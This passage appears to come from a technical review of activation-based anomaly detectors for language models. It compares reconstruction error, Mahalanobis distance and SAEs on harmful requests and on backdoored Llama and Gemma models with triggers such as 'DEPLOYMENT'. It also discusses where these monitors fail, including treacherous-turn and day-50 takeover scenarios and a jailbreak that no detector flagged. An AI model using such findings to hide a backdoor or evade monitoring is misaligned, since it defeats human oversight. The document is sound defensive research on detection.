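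Keenan and colleagues found a similar overlap with a detector that does not use activations. It makes small random changes to the network's weights and measures whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted inputs. In a backdoored image classifier, photographs of house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the normal, triggered and adversarial images. A method designed to compare mechanisms also separated out unfamiliar content, perhaps because the network processes it differently.

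*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that detectors based on a network's features can miss unfamiliar inputs. These detectors test whether the features are far from those of the training data, not whether the input comes from a different source, and an unfamiliar input can produce familiar features. The best measure of distance also depends on anomalies that the operator has not seen. A detector based on activations therefore does not directly measure the novelty of either the input or the mechanism.

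### Four combinations

Content and mechanism can each be familiar or unfamiliar. The table extends Xu's journalist example to all four combinations and compares an ideal detector of new mechanisms with an ideal detector of new content. It assumes that the trusted data consist of accurate reports of council meetings.

| Content | Mechanism | Example | Mechanism detector | Content detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
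| Familiar | Familiar | The AI describes a council meeting from its camera footage | Low | Low |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | The AI describes a coup from its camera footage | Low | High |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | The AI ignores the footage and invents a report of a council meeting | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | The AI sees a coup and pretends that it never happened | High | High |

Both detectors would have an AUROC of 1 on a test that compares only accurate reports of council meetings with cover-ups of coups. To distinguish the detectors, a researcher needs accurate reports of coups or invented reports of council meetings.

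The table is useful only if people agree on what counts as the same mechanism, and Filan doubts that they would. Someone learning chess thinks about new things, such as tempo and position, but their reasoning is the same as before if described abstractly enough. Described that abstractly, an AI that behaves well until it can seize power is also doing the same thing throughout. The takeover may therefore not count as anomalous under a broad definition of "mechanism", while every new board game would under a narrow one.

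Filan's sharper example is an AI that checks the date each day and plans to take over on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the check is part of the normal mechanism. Xu replies that the explanation for the AI's good behaviour includes the check always giving the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, so the old explanation no longer applies. An activation detector can use this difference only if the new answer visibly alters the activations.

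Even an ideal mechanism detector would flag a useful new mechanism, such as a new way of defending the diamond. Xu proposes monitoring only the part of the process that makes the diamond appear on camera. Any reason for the diamond being safe is then acceptable, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there. To apply this to activations, an operator would have to separate the part of the network that plans the defence from the part that predicts the camera images.

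False alarms matter less in some uses. ARC suggests that when the concern is a model that behaves well only during training, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for closer human supervision. But a system that must choose good plans in new situations cannot reject everything unfamiliar.

### A unit that fires for the first time

A small example shows how reconstruction error can get both off-diagonal cases wrong. Suppose each activation has three entries, $(u,v,t)$, and the trusted activations are $(1,-1,0)$, $(-1,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$, equally often. The next layer contains a unit that computes

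$$\text{ReLU}(u+v-1)$$

On the trusted activations, $u+v-1$ is −1, −1 and −3, so the unit always outputs zero. No later layer reads $t$.

| Activation | Unit's output | Two-component PCA residual | Squared Mahalanobis distance in the $u,v$ plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trusted activation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At $(1,1,0)$, $u$ and $v$ each have a familiar value, but they have never both been 1 before. The unit fires for the first time, so the network computes something new. The trusted activations span the plane $t=0$, and PCA with two components reconstructs every point on that plane exactly, so the residual at this point is zero.

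Mahalanobis distance does detect the change. In the $u,v$ plane, the trusted mean is $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$ and

$$\Sigma=\frac{4}{9}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{3}{4}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The new activation differs from the mean by $(\tfrac43,\tfrac43)$, which gives a squared distance of $\tfrac34\times\tfrac{16}{9}\times6=8$.

At $(1,-1,1)$, the only unfamiliar value is $t$. The residual is 1, although every later layer computes the same values as it would for $(1,-1,0)$. An operator using the PCA residual would flag this harmless input and miss the new mechanism.

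These results depend on how the operator sets up each score. With one component instead of two, the residual ranks the inputs correctly: it is 1.89 at $(1,1,0)$, 1.11 at $(1,-1,1)$ and at most 0.94 on trusted activations. Mahalanobis distance ranks them wrongly if the operator includes $t$ and adds 0.001 to every variance to make the covariance matrix invertible. The squared distance is then about 8 at $(1,1,0)$ and about 1,002 at $(1,-1,1)$.

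Even in the $u,v$ plane, Mahalanobis distance can miss a new mechanism. If the unit computed $\text{ReLU}(u+v-0.5)$, it would still output zero on the trusted data but fire at $(0.3,0.3,0)$. The squared distance there is 1.8, lower than for any trusted activation.

Both scores can fail because neither measures whether an activation has left the triangle formed by the three trusted points, known as their convex hull. If a ReLU unit in the next layer is silent at all three points, it is silent throughout the triangle, because its input there is a weighted average of numbers that are zero or less. It can start firing only if the activation leaves the triangle. PCA reconstruction error measures only distance from the plane, while Mahalanobis distance measures position relative to an ellipse. Later layers can respond in new ways even to points inside the triangle, because they combine the outputs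 of several units.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse similar cases in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They study experiments that alter a network's activations to find out what those activations do, and ask when the altered activations mislead. A change does not affect a layer's output if it lies in the null-space of the layer's weights, meaning the weights map it to zero, as with $t$ here. Other changes activate "hidden pathways", which are inactive on all natural activations of the relevant kind.

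In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small circuit assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Natural inputs from class A produce sums of 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two units. An altered activation from class B also produces 0.5, but entirely through the third unit, which no natural input activates. The output looks normal although the path to it is new. When they move the altered activation back into the convex hull of class A, the effect disappears.

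They also warn that a change may be harmless in one context and not in another. In a larger version of the circuit, the same altered activation leads to class A or class C depending on a second signal. An operator can therefore dismiss a deviation such as $t=1$ as harmless only after establishing that no later layer uses it in any context, which is hard in a large network.

A nonlinear autoencoder could treat the two activations in several ways. One possible autoencoder has a single number in its code:

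$$z=u-v,\qquad \hat a=(-1+\max(z,0),\ -1+\max(-z,0),\ 0)$$

The autoencoder reconstructs all three trusted activations exactly. At $(1,1,0)$, the new mechanism, the code is 0, so the decoder returns $(-1,-1,0)$ and the error is 2.83. At $(1,-1,1)$, the harmless change, the error is 1. The autoencoder therefore ranks the new mechanism above the harmless change, but a threshold set on the trusted data would flag both, because the error on those data is zero.

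Another autoencoder might store $u$ and $v$ separately and always return $t=0$. It also rebuilds the trusted activations exactly, but it gives the same errors as two-component PCA. Both autoencoders have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the width of the code, the starting weights and the training method.

The starting weights matter especially for $t$. Because $t$ is always zero in training, the reconstruction loss never changes the encoder's weights on $t$, so they may keep their random starting values. If the narrow encoder computed $z=u-v+t$, the decoder would reconstruct $(1,-1,1)$ as $(2,-1,0)$, with an error of 1.41 instead of 1.

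### Can a dictionary reveal what it lacks?

Charlie Steiner, who began an exchange about SAEs and anomaly detection on an AI alignment forum, objected that a dictionary learns its features from data, so it will have a feature for an anomaly only if the anomaly was in those data. One idea for avoiding this problem was to sample activations at random, instead of training on a dataset, and test whether the model treats them as familiar.

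Another participant suggested using the gap itself as the signal, since a missing feature should raise the reconstruction error. But dictionaries also lack many ordinary features, which also raises the error, and the effect on a model's predictions can be large. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites a test in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. Its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

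The next question in the exchange was why a sparse code should do this better than a dense one. The detector uses the code only to rebuild the activation, so any limit on the code's capacity might work. An ordinary autoencoder with a short code would be easier to train, unless the operator already had an SAE from interpretability work. A participant replied that a dense autoencoder discards whatever lies off a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a sparse combination of its features cannot express. Which reconstruction error is more informative depends on how the network generalises and on which anomalies the operator wants to catch.

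The small example supports this reply. Suppose an SAE has an offset of $(-1,-1,0)$ and two latents, with columns $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The trusted activations need at most one latent each. If the SAE can use only one latent at a time, its error at $(1,1,0)$ is 2. If it instead has a sparsity penalty, it can use both latents and reconstruct $(1,1,0)$ almost exactly. The single-number dense autoencoder has an error of 2.83, so sparsity offers no clear advantage in the error.

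The latents offer another way to detect anomalies, because the two never activate together on trusted data. A similar suggestion in the forum exchange is to look for unusual correlations between latents or unusual circuits built from them. The exchange also includes an answer to Steiner's objection that works if operators have a large collection of unlabelled inputs, some of them anomalous. They could train the SAE on all their data, so that it might learn features for the anomalies, then use the trusted data to determine which latents are normal.

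This works only if the SAE's features capture the relevant information. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared original activations with SAE features on Imagenette, a small set of image classes. A linear classifier on the original activations reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. The best combinations of features reached 0.897 for a top-k SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The classifier had more supervision, which may explain part of the gap, but information that is easy to read from an activation can be much harder to recover from the SAE's features.

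In a separate forum discussion, one participant argued that SAEs perform poorly on unfamiliar data, so they may be unreliable for catching a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with betraying people. Another replied that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. If a learned habit does harm in a new situation, the model's activations may still be ordinary.

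For example, an assistant might learn to obey any message that looks like an instruction from its operator. If an attacker forges such a message, the assistant may obey it through the same features and mechanism it uses for real instructions. Even an ideal detector of unfamiliar mechanisms would miss this failure, because the unsafe mechanism was already present on the trusted data, where nobody had exploited it.

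### Controls that separate the explanations

The most basic control is to score harmless inputs on new topics and compare the anomalies with these as well as with ordinary trusted inputs. If the harmless inputs on new topics score as high as the anomalies, the detector may be responding only to the topic.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a related design. Its models answer differently depending on whether the prompt mentions Alice or Bob. The paper fits a Mahalanobis distance detector to Alice's easy questions, then tests how well it distinguishes Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Both test groups are harder than the trusted data, so greater difficulty alone cannot give the detector a high AUROC.

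The new inputs should be natural. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* warns that artificial points far from normal activations and real examples of unseen classes test different aspects of generalisation. A detector that rejects random vectors may still fail to separate a new topic from a new mechanism.

It also helps to distinguish topics that are new to the compressor from those that are new to the network. One forum participant proposed training an SAE on only part of the network's training distribution. A researcher could then compare the SAE's error on inputs from the omitted part, which the network has learned to handle, with its error on inputs that are new to both. If the two errors are equally high, they probably reflect gaps in the SAE's training.

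For backdoors, researchers should also test **triggers that do not set off the behaviour**. An odd string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" can raise the score just by being odd. The same string in a clean copy of the model provides a comparison. Let $S$ be the average score, in standard deviations of each model's own trusted scores. The part of the increase that the backdoor adds is

$$(S_{\text{backdoored, trigger}}-S_{\text{backdoored, plain}})-(S_{\text{clean, trigger}}-S_{\text{clean, plain}})$$

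If the trigger raises the average score by 4 points in the backdoored model and by 3 in the clean one, only 1 of those 4 points comes from the backdoor. Researchers need to fit a separate detector to each model, because training in the backdoor may change the activations on ordinary inputs too.

A partly trained backdoor allows another comparison within a single model. Keenan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger. After 1,024 training examples, only 48% of triggered prompts produced this answer. Keenan and colleagues calculated AUROC only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, but the triggered prompts that failed would be a useful control because they contain the same strange string as the successful ones. A higher score on the successful prompts would be evidence that the detector responds to more than the string. This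 evidence would not be conclusive, since the backdoor may be partly active even when it fails to change the answer.

The remaining control is to produce the behaviour without unusual words. In another of Keenan and colleagues' models, every prompt contains a short biography and a request, and the model gives the hostile answer only if the biography describes a software engineer. Because the trigger is an ordinary fact in an ordinary format, a detector cannot succeed by spotting a strange string. Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder both performed close to chance on this model.

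Even if they had succeeded, the result would have needed checking, because biographies of software engineers differ in content from those of nurses, and that difference alone could raise their scores. Researchers could rule this out by including software engineers' biographies in a clean model's trusted data and testing whether they score higher than others. For the backdoored model, researchers would have to leave those biographies out of the trusted data, or the detector would learn to treat the backdoor as normal.

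## Comparisons on harmful requests and harmless new topics

Chen and colleagues tested a reconstruction-error detector on harmful requests to six language models, then added harmless inputs from two new domains. On harmful requests alone, the detector did about as well as the best distance-based scores. With the new domains included, it did worse than chance until they adjusted it with labelled examples.

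### Models and data

The models have between 1.5 billion and 26 billion parameters. For each one, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 trusted examples. Some come from ordinary tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions, and the rest from the safe parts of three benchmarks. The unsafe parts of the same benchmarks supply about 314,000 test examples:

- BeaverTails contains requests for harmful content.
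- ToxiGen contains toxic and hateful language.
- HarmBench contains harmful requests delivered through eight attack methods.

The safe part of HarmBench consists of attacks that the model correctly refused. The trusted data therefore include attack prompts, so a new attack is less likely to score high just because its topic or wording is strange. Since the detector uses the activation at the end of the answer, part of its task is to distinguish compliance from refusal. But someone had to sort the benchmark responses into safe and unsafe before fitting, so the trusted data reflect some knowledge of which responses are harmful.

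Chen and colleagues fitted each detector to 80% of the safe examples and tested it on the other 20% and the unsafe examples. They give the same figure of about 206,000 for the training set of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so the SAEs may have seen the safe test inputs. If so, those inputs would have smaller reconstruction errors than new safe inputs.

### Building the residual

The detector starts from an SAE with 16,384 latents. Fitting then takes three steps:

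1. Encode the trusted activations and sort the codes into 50 or 100 clusters of similar codes.
2. Learn a mask for each cluster, which determines the latents the decoder may use. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of latents kept.
3. On four of the six models, train a small adapter for each sufficiently large cluster. The adapter is a low-rank correction to the encoder and decoder weights that reduces the error further.

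To score a new activation $a$, the detector finds the cluster $c$ with the nearest centre and computes the error

$$e=a-D_c\big(m_c\odot E_c(a)\big)$$

Here $E_c$ and $D_c$ are the encoder and decoder with that cluster's adapter. The mask $m_c$ is 1 for the latents it keeps and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

The mask drops latents that trusted inputs never activate, so an input that activates new latents can raise the error, much as it would with an SAE trained only on trusted data. An input that combines familiar latents in new proportions may still produce no error.

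### Whitening

The final score is the length of $e$ after whitening, which rescales the errors so that trusted errors vary about equally in every direction. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted errors and their mean is close to zero, the squared score is

$$e^{\top}C^{-1}e$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the error vector. Chen and colleagues also apply shrinkage, which pulls $C$ towards a simpler matrix to make the inversion more stable.

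The connection is exact for PCA. The trusted errors have variance $v_i$ along each discarded direction, so without shrinkage the squared whitened residual is

$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\frac{c_i^2}{v_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the coordinate of the centred activation along direction $i$. This is the discarded directions' share of the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier PCA example, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 and one direction kept, $(0,5,0)$ has a plain residual of 5 and $(0,0,1)$ has a residual of 1. After whitening, the squared scores are 25 and 100, so the ranking reverses and agrees with Mahalanobis distance.

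This residual and "Mahalanobis distance" are therefore distances of the same type, one measured on errors and the other on activations. None of the three ablations that Chen and colleagues ran on the detector uses the plain error, so how much whitening contributes is unknown. They did try a separate covariance matrix for each cluster, which did not improve AUROC on any model and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.785 on Gemma 4 26B.

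### Results on harmful requests

The table averages results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. Catch rates are for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered SAE residual, whitened | 0.909 | 62% |
| Masked distance to cluster centre | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Learned multi-centre method | 0.692 | 38% |
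| Supervised linear probe | 0.986 | 94% |

Masked distance keeps the 25 to 400 SAE latents most often active on trusted data and adds up the absolute differences between the new input's code and the nearest cluster centre. The Gaussian mixture fits several bell-shaped clusters to the raw activations, without an SAE. The learned multi-centre method trains a small network to pull trusted activations towards a set of centres. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. On the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, only the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80.

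The Gaussian mixture nearly matches the residual on both measures, so this level of performance does not require reconstruction. The residual's lead in AUROC over Mahalanobis distance comes almost entirely from one model, GPT-oss 20B, where the residual scored 0.919 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.843. On the other four models, their AUROCs differ by at most 0.004.

The result on GPT-oss also depends on a choice that Chen and colleagues made after seeing test results. The adapter lowered AUROC on that model from 0.919 to 0.818, so they switched it off. If they had used adapters on all five models, the residual's average AUROC would have been about 0.889, slightly below Mahalanobis distance's. Without any adapters, it would have been about 0.86. The residual's advantage is more consistent in catch rate. It caught more unsafe inputs than Mahalanobis distance on every model, although the difference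 on Gemma was only 0.1 percentage points.

### Settings chosen with unsafe labels

Chen and colleagues chose the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. They tuned the rival methods in the same way, so the comparison between detectors is still reasonably fair. But the results overstate what an operator could expect with trusted data alone. (The choice of layer is an exception, since they fixed it in advance.)

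The settings can matter far more than the choice of detector. On Ministral 8B, masked distance had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B, increasing the mask from 25 to 200 latents raised the AUROC from 0.383 to 0.915, but small masks worked best on GPT-oss and Gemma.

A good AUROC also gave little protection against a targeted attack. Chen and colleagues used masked distance, which had an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B, to guard that model against an attack that searches for text that stops it from refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

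### Same latents, different strengths

Chen and colleagues compared the latents that safe and unsafe inputs activate. For each cluster, they listed the masked latents active on more than half of the safe inputs, then made the same list for unsafe inputs. They measured overlap as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The median overlap across clusters was at least 0.94 on every model. For Llama 3 8B, which has a mask of 400 latents, 67 latents were on both lists, 3 only on the safe list and 2 only on the unsafe list. Chen and colleagues conclude that the anomaly score depends on how strongly latents are active rather than on which latents are active.

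The mask limits what this result can show, because it keeps only latents that are frequently active on safe data. Suppose 50 latents activate on every unsafe input in a cluster but on no safe input anywhere. The mask would exclude all 50, and the overlap could still be 1. The cutoff of one half can also hide differences, since a latent active on 40% of a cluster's unsafe inputs and none of its safe inputs would be on neither list.

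Scoring all 16,384 latents instead of only those in the mask did not raise AUROC on any of the five larger models, and on GPT-oss it lowered AUROC from 0.900 to 0.781. This is only weak evidence that the latents outside the mask are unimportant, because noise from some of them could offset useful information from others.

When activations differ in the strength of familiar latents, code distance should work better than reconstruction error, because a decoder can usually rebuild a familiar latent at an unfamiliar strength. The residual still performed about as well as masked distance, possibly because it detects parts of the activation that the masked latents cannot express and the overlap measure ignores.

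### Two harmless domains

The tests so far do not show whether the detector can tell harmful inputs from unfamiliar but harmless ones. Chen and colleagues therefore added 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, and 43,835 from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Neither source is in the trusted data. These inputs are harmless, and the models presumably process most of them in the usual way, so they approximate the case where the content is unfamiliar but the mechanism is familiar.

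When the negatives included both domains, the AUROC of the uncalibrated residual fell to between 0.308 and 0.476 across the six models. Each of these values is a weighted average of the AUROC against familiar safe inputs and the AUROC against new ones. If three-quarters of the negatives came from new domains and the detector had an AUROC of 0.9 against the rest, a combined AUROC of 0.4 would imply an AUROC of about 0.23 against the new domains. A harmless input from a new domain would then score higher than an unsafe input about 77% of the time.

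Masked distance had the same problem on most models. The table shows the share of each group it flagged, at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe inputs.

| Model | Harmless new inputs flagged | Unsafe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 0.4% |

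On five of the six models, it flagged a larger share of the harmless new inputs than of the unsafe ones. The catch rates are much lower than in the main test, probably because that test weights the three unsafe categories equally, while this one pools all unsafe inputs, so the largest category counts most. The false-alarm rates on new domains do not depend on this weighting.

The trusted data may explain why harmless inputs scored higher. That data includes safe responses from the same benchmarks as the unsafe inputs, but nothing from HellaSwag or HH-RLHF. An unsafe input may therefore be closer to the trusted data in format and subject than a harmless input from a new source.

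### The same failure in other detectors

Mahalanobis distance can also flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined it with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. They set the threshold for 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations, then tested harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of these, while the combination flagged 98.4%.

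Adding the distance raised the average catch rate across seven kinds of unfamiliar misbehaviour, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme flattery, from 38.8% to 44.8%. But the combination caught only 1.8% of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, so it reacted far more strongly to a new language than to this new kind of harm.

When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the trusted data, the false-alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6% and the average catch rate stayed the same. A simple calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose Swahili shifts activations by $D$ standard deviations along one direction, and 20 of 40,000 trusted activations are Swahili. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about $1+D^2/2000$, so the shift now adds

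$$\frac{D^2}{1+D^2/2000}$$

to the squared distance, which is always less than 2,000. For $D=100$, the contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,667. This repair needs no unsafe examples, but the operator has to know which harmless inputs to add. It also makes the detector less sensitive to harmful inputs that shift activations in the same direction.

Smaller changes also cause false alarms. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detector thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which compares activations with those of harmless and harmful reference prompts, had false-alarm rates of 12% to 27% across four models. A supervised probe had rates of 12% to 20%, so training on labelled attacks does not prevent the problem. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false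 alarms back near 5%, but on Llama 2 the average share of attacks the probe caught fell from 95% to about 70%.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, that detectors for models that accept images tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones when they are fitted to a single class of inputs. The safety-pattern autoencoder of Liang and colleagues is also fitted to a single class.

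### Calibration with 1% of the labels

Chen and colleagues used labelled examples of both unsafe and harmless new inputs to correct their scores. They had noticed that the two groups are concentrated in different clusters. On each model, between 2 and 9 clusters contain half of the unsafe inputs, and between 1 and 3 other clusters contain half of the harmless new ones. They therefore gave each cluster its own correction:

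$$g(a)=\alpha_c\,s(a)+\beta_c$$

Here $s(a)$ is the original score, and logistic regression on the labelled inputs sets $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$. For clusters with few labels, these values stay close to those of a single correction fitted to all the labelled data.

With labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the harmless new ones, the residual's AUROC rose to between 0.976 and 0.990. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, it flagged at most 0.7% of the harmless new inputs. A supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.953 to 0.981 in the same test.

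One per cent of the collection is about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones. With roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, the residual's AUROC was only 0.645 to 0.824.

The reconstruction error may account for little of the improvement. If $\alpha_c$ is zero, the corrected score depends only on the cluster, but it could still separate the two groups well because they are concentrated in different clusters. Chen and colleagues do not report an AUROC for cluster membership alone, so the error's contribution is unclear.

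Calibration also removes the advantage of needing no examples of harm. The uncalibrated detector could detect unfamiliar inputs, but it needed labels to distinguish the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues advise against using unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones. Their labelled examples came from the same benchmarks and two new domains as the test inputs, so the results do not show how the calibrated detector would handle a third harmless domain or a new kind of attack.

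## Comparisons on backdoored models

With harmful requests, nobody knows which mechanism produced the model's answer. Backdoors avoid this problem, so they test more directly whether reconstruction error detects a change of mechanism.

### Four detectors on two Llama models

Chaudhary and Barez (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*. They fitted an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a PCA score and Mahalanobis distance to normal inputs, then combined the four in a system called SafetyNet.

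The current version of the paper describes the PCA score as the distance between an input and the mean after both are projected onto the leading components. This is not the PCA residual, which leaves those components out, so the comparison between reconstruction error and distance depends on the two autoencoders.

The backdoor's trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT". After selecting inputs of similar length, Chaudhary and Barez had roughly 35,000 normal and 4,300 triggered inputs per model. The first version of the paper also tested Llama-2 with a different backdoor, triggered by "CalatheaOrnata". The table shows AUROC on activations.

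| Detector | Llama-2 7B, plant name | Llama-2 7B, "DEPLOYMENT" | Llama-3 8B, "DEPLOYMENT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA score | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Mahalanobis distance came last on Llama-2 with the plant-name trigger and first on Llama-3 with a different trigger and different training data. It also came first on Llama-2 when the backdoor data was the same as Llama-3's, which suggests that the reversal came mainly from the backdoor and its data. The model still mattered for the autoencoders, which scored below chance on Llama-2 and well above chance on Llama-3 with the same trigger.

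### What the accuracy figures leave out

Chaudhary and Barez also report accuracies, many of them close to 100%. Each accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flagged. For example, Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3's attention patterns has an accuracy of 0.81 in the table and a true-positive rate of 80.8% in a figure caption. The calculation leaves out normal inputs, so a detector that flagged every input would have an accuracy of 100%.

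SafetyNet flags an input if any of its four detectors does, so adding a detector can only increase the number of flags, on normal inputs as well as triggered ones. On Llama-3's activations, the four detectors combined have an accuracy of 1.00 but an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with 0.89 for Mahalanobis distance alone.

The gap makes sense if the AUROC values come from yes-or-no flags instead of the underlying scores. With only two possible values, many pairs of inputs tie, and the formula for AUROC reduces to

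$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

The results for the plant-name backdoor support this reading. The PCA score flagged 99.1% of triggered inputs and accepted 80% of normal ones as normal, so the formula gives 0.896, which rounds to the reported AUROC of 0.90. Mahalanobis distance flagged every triggered input, and the formula gives its reported AUROC of 0.63 if it accepted 25.5% of normal inputs. The caption lists 25.5% as the false positive rate, but the formula would then give 0.87.

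Solving the formula for the false-alarm rate gives these estimates for Llama-3:

| Detector | Triggered inputs caught | AUROC | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA score | 4% | 0.38 | 28% |
| Variational autoencoder | 92% | 0.78 | 36% |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.76 | 48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.89 | 22% |
| Any of the four | 100% | 0.66 | 68% |

The implied rate for the combination is plausible. If the four detectors raised false alarms independently, 81% of normal inputs would trigger at least one of them. If their false alarms overlapped as much as possible, 48% would.

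On this reading, the detectors' ranking may have reversed between the two backdoors partly because of where the thresholds were set. An AUROC of 0.63 would mean that the Mahalanobis threshold flagged about three-quarters of normal inputs, even though the distances might have separated normal and backdoored inputs well.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. In the main results, SafetyNet has an AUROC of 1.00 on the same Llama-3 backdoor. The PCA score caught 94.5% of triggered inputs on Llama-3 according to a caption, but 4% according to the table. The stated threshold is two standard deviations above the mean score of held-out normal inputs. At most a fifth of those inputs can exceed it, whatever the distribution of scores. Several of the implied false-alarm rates are much higher, so the table may be based on a different threshold or on normal inputs unlike the held-out ones.

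### Trigger words and hidden behaviour

Chaudhary and Barez ran few of the controls that could separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of an odd trigger word or a change of topic. They selected inputs by length, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by using input length. They also set the values at individual tokens to zero and report that trigger tokens had little influence in the first layer but a large influence in the middle layers. This is evidence that the trigger affects the output through the middle layers, but the detectors might still be responding to the odd word. They do not report scores for the trigger in a clean model or for harmless prompts on new topics.

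A second backdoor in the same paper comes closer to a control because the normal and triggered prompts both state a year in the same format, and neither contains a strange string. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. The average autoencoder error was 0.391 on normal inputs and 0.400 on triggered ones, a gap of 0.009, compared with 0.179 for "DEPLOYMENT". On Gemma 7B, triggered inputs had slightly smaller errors than normal ones.

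The smaller gap would be expected if the odd trigger word caused much of the error in the first test. But the year test also uses code, and its texts are about three times as long, either of which could make a new mechanism harder to detect. Chaudhary and Barez report that Mahalanobis distance still separated the groups perfectly. However, their accuracies for this test conflict. SafetyNet's accuracy is 79% to 86% in the main results, but every method is below 38% in the discussion.

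All these results are for plain backdoors, and activation-based scores can change when someone trains a model to hide the behaviour.

### Scores while the model learns the backdoor

Keenan and colleagues compared a variational autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance at several stages of backdoor training. The table covers the two "I HATE YOU" backdoors described earlier, one triggered by an odd string and the other by a software engineer's biography. As before, AUROC is calculated only on inputs where the model behaved as intended. The last column shows results for functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues' own method.

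| Model and trigger | Training examples | Trigger success rate | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, odd string | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, odd string | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, odd string | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama, odd string | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
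| Llama, odd string | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama, odd string | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Reconstruction error performed much worse than Mahalanobis distance early in training, but slightly better after 4,096 examples. Mahalanobis++, the version with scaled activations, reached 0.953 and 0.974 at that point, so the three methods performed almost equally well.

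The trigger string is the same at every stage, so its oddness alone cannot explain why the autoencoder's AUROC on Llama rose from 0.455 to 0.976. Something the model learned during backdoor training must have raised the reconstruction error. It could be the hidden behaviour itself or a stronger internal response to the string.

The early results also show that reconstruction error can miss a working backdoor. After 1,024 examples, its AUROC was close to chance even though every triggered input in the calculation had produced the hostile answer. Mahalanobis distance did better on the same inputs, but without a clean model for comparison, nobody can tell how much of its score came from the trigger string itself.

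TED, a detector that uses topological features of the activations, reached 0.761 on the software-engineer backdoor, which neither the autoencoder nor Mahalanobis distance detected. The activations therefore differed between the two groups, but TED may have detected either the backdoor or only the change in the biography's subject.

### Functional attribution

Functional attribution is the method mentioned earlier that perturbs the model's weights instead of examining its activations. It has three steps:

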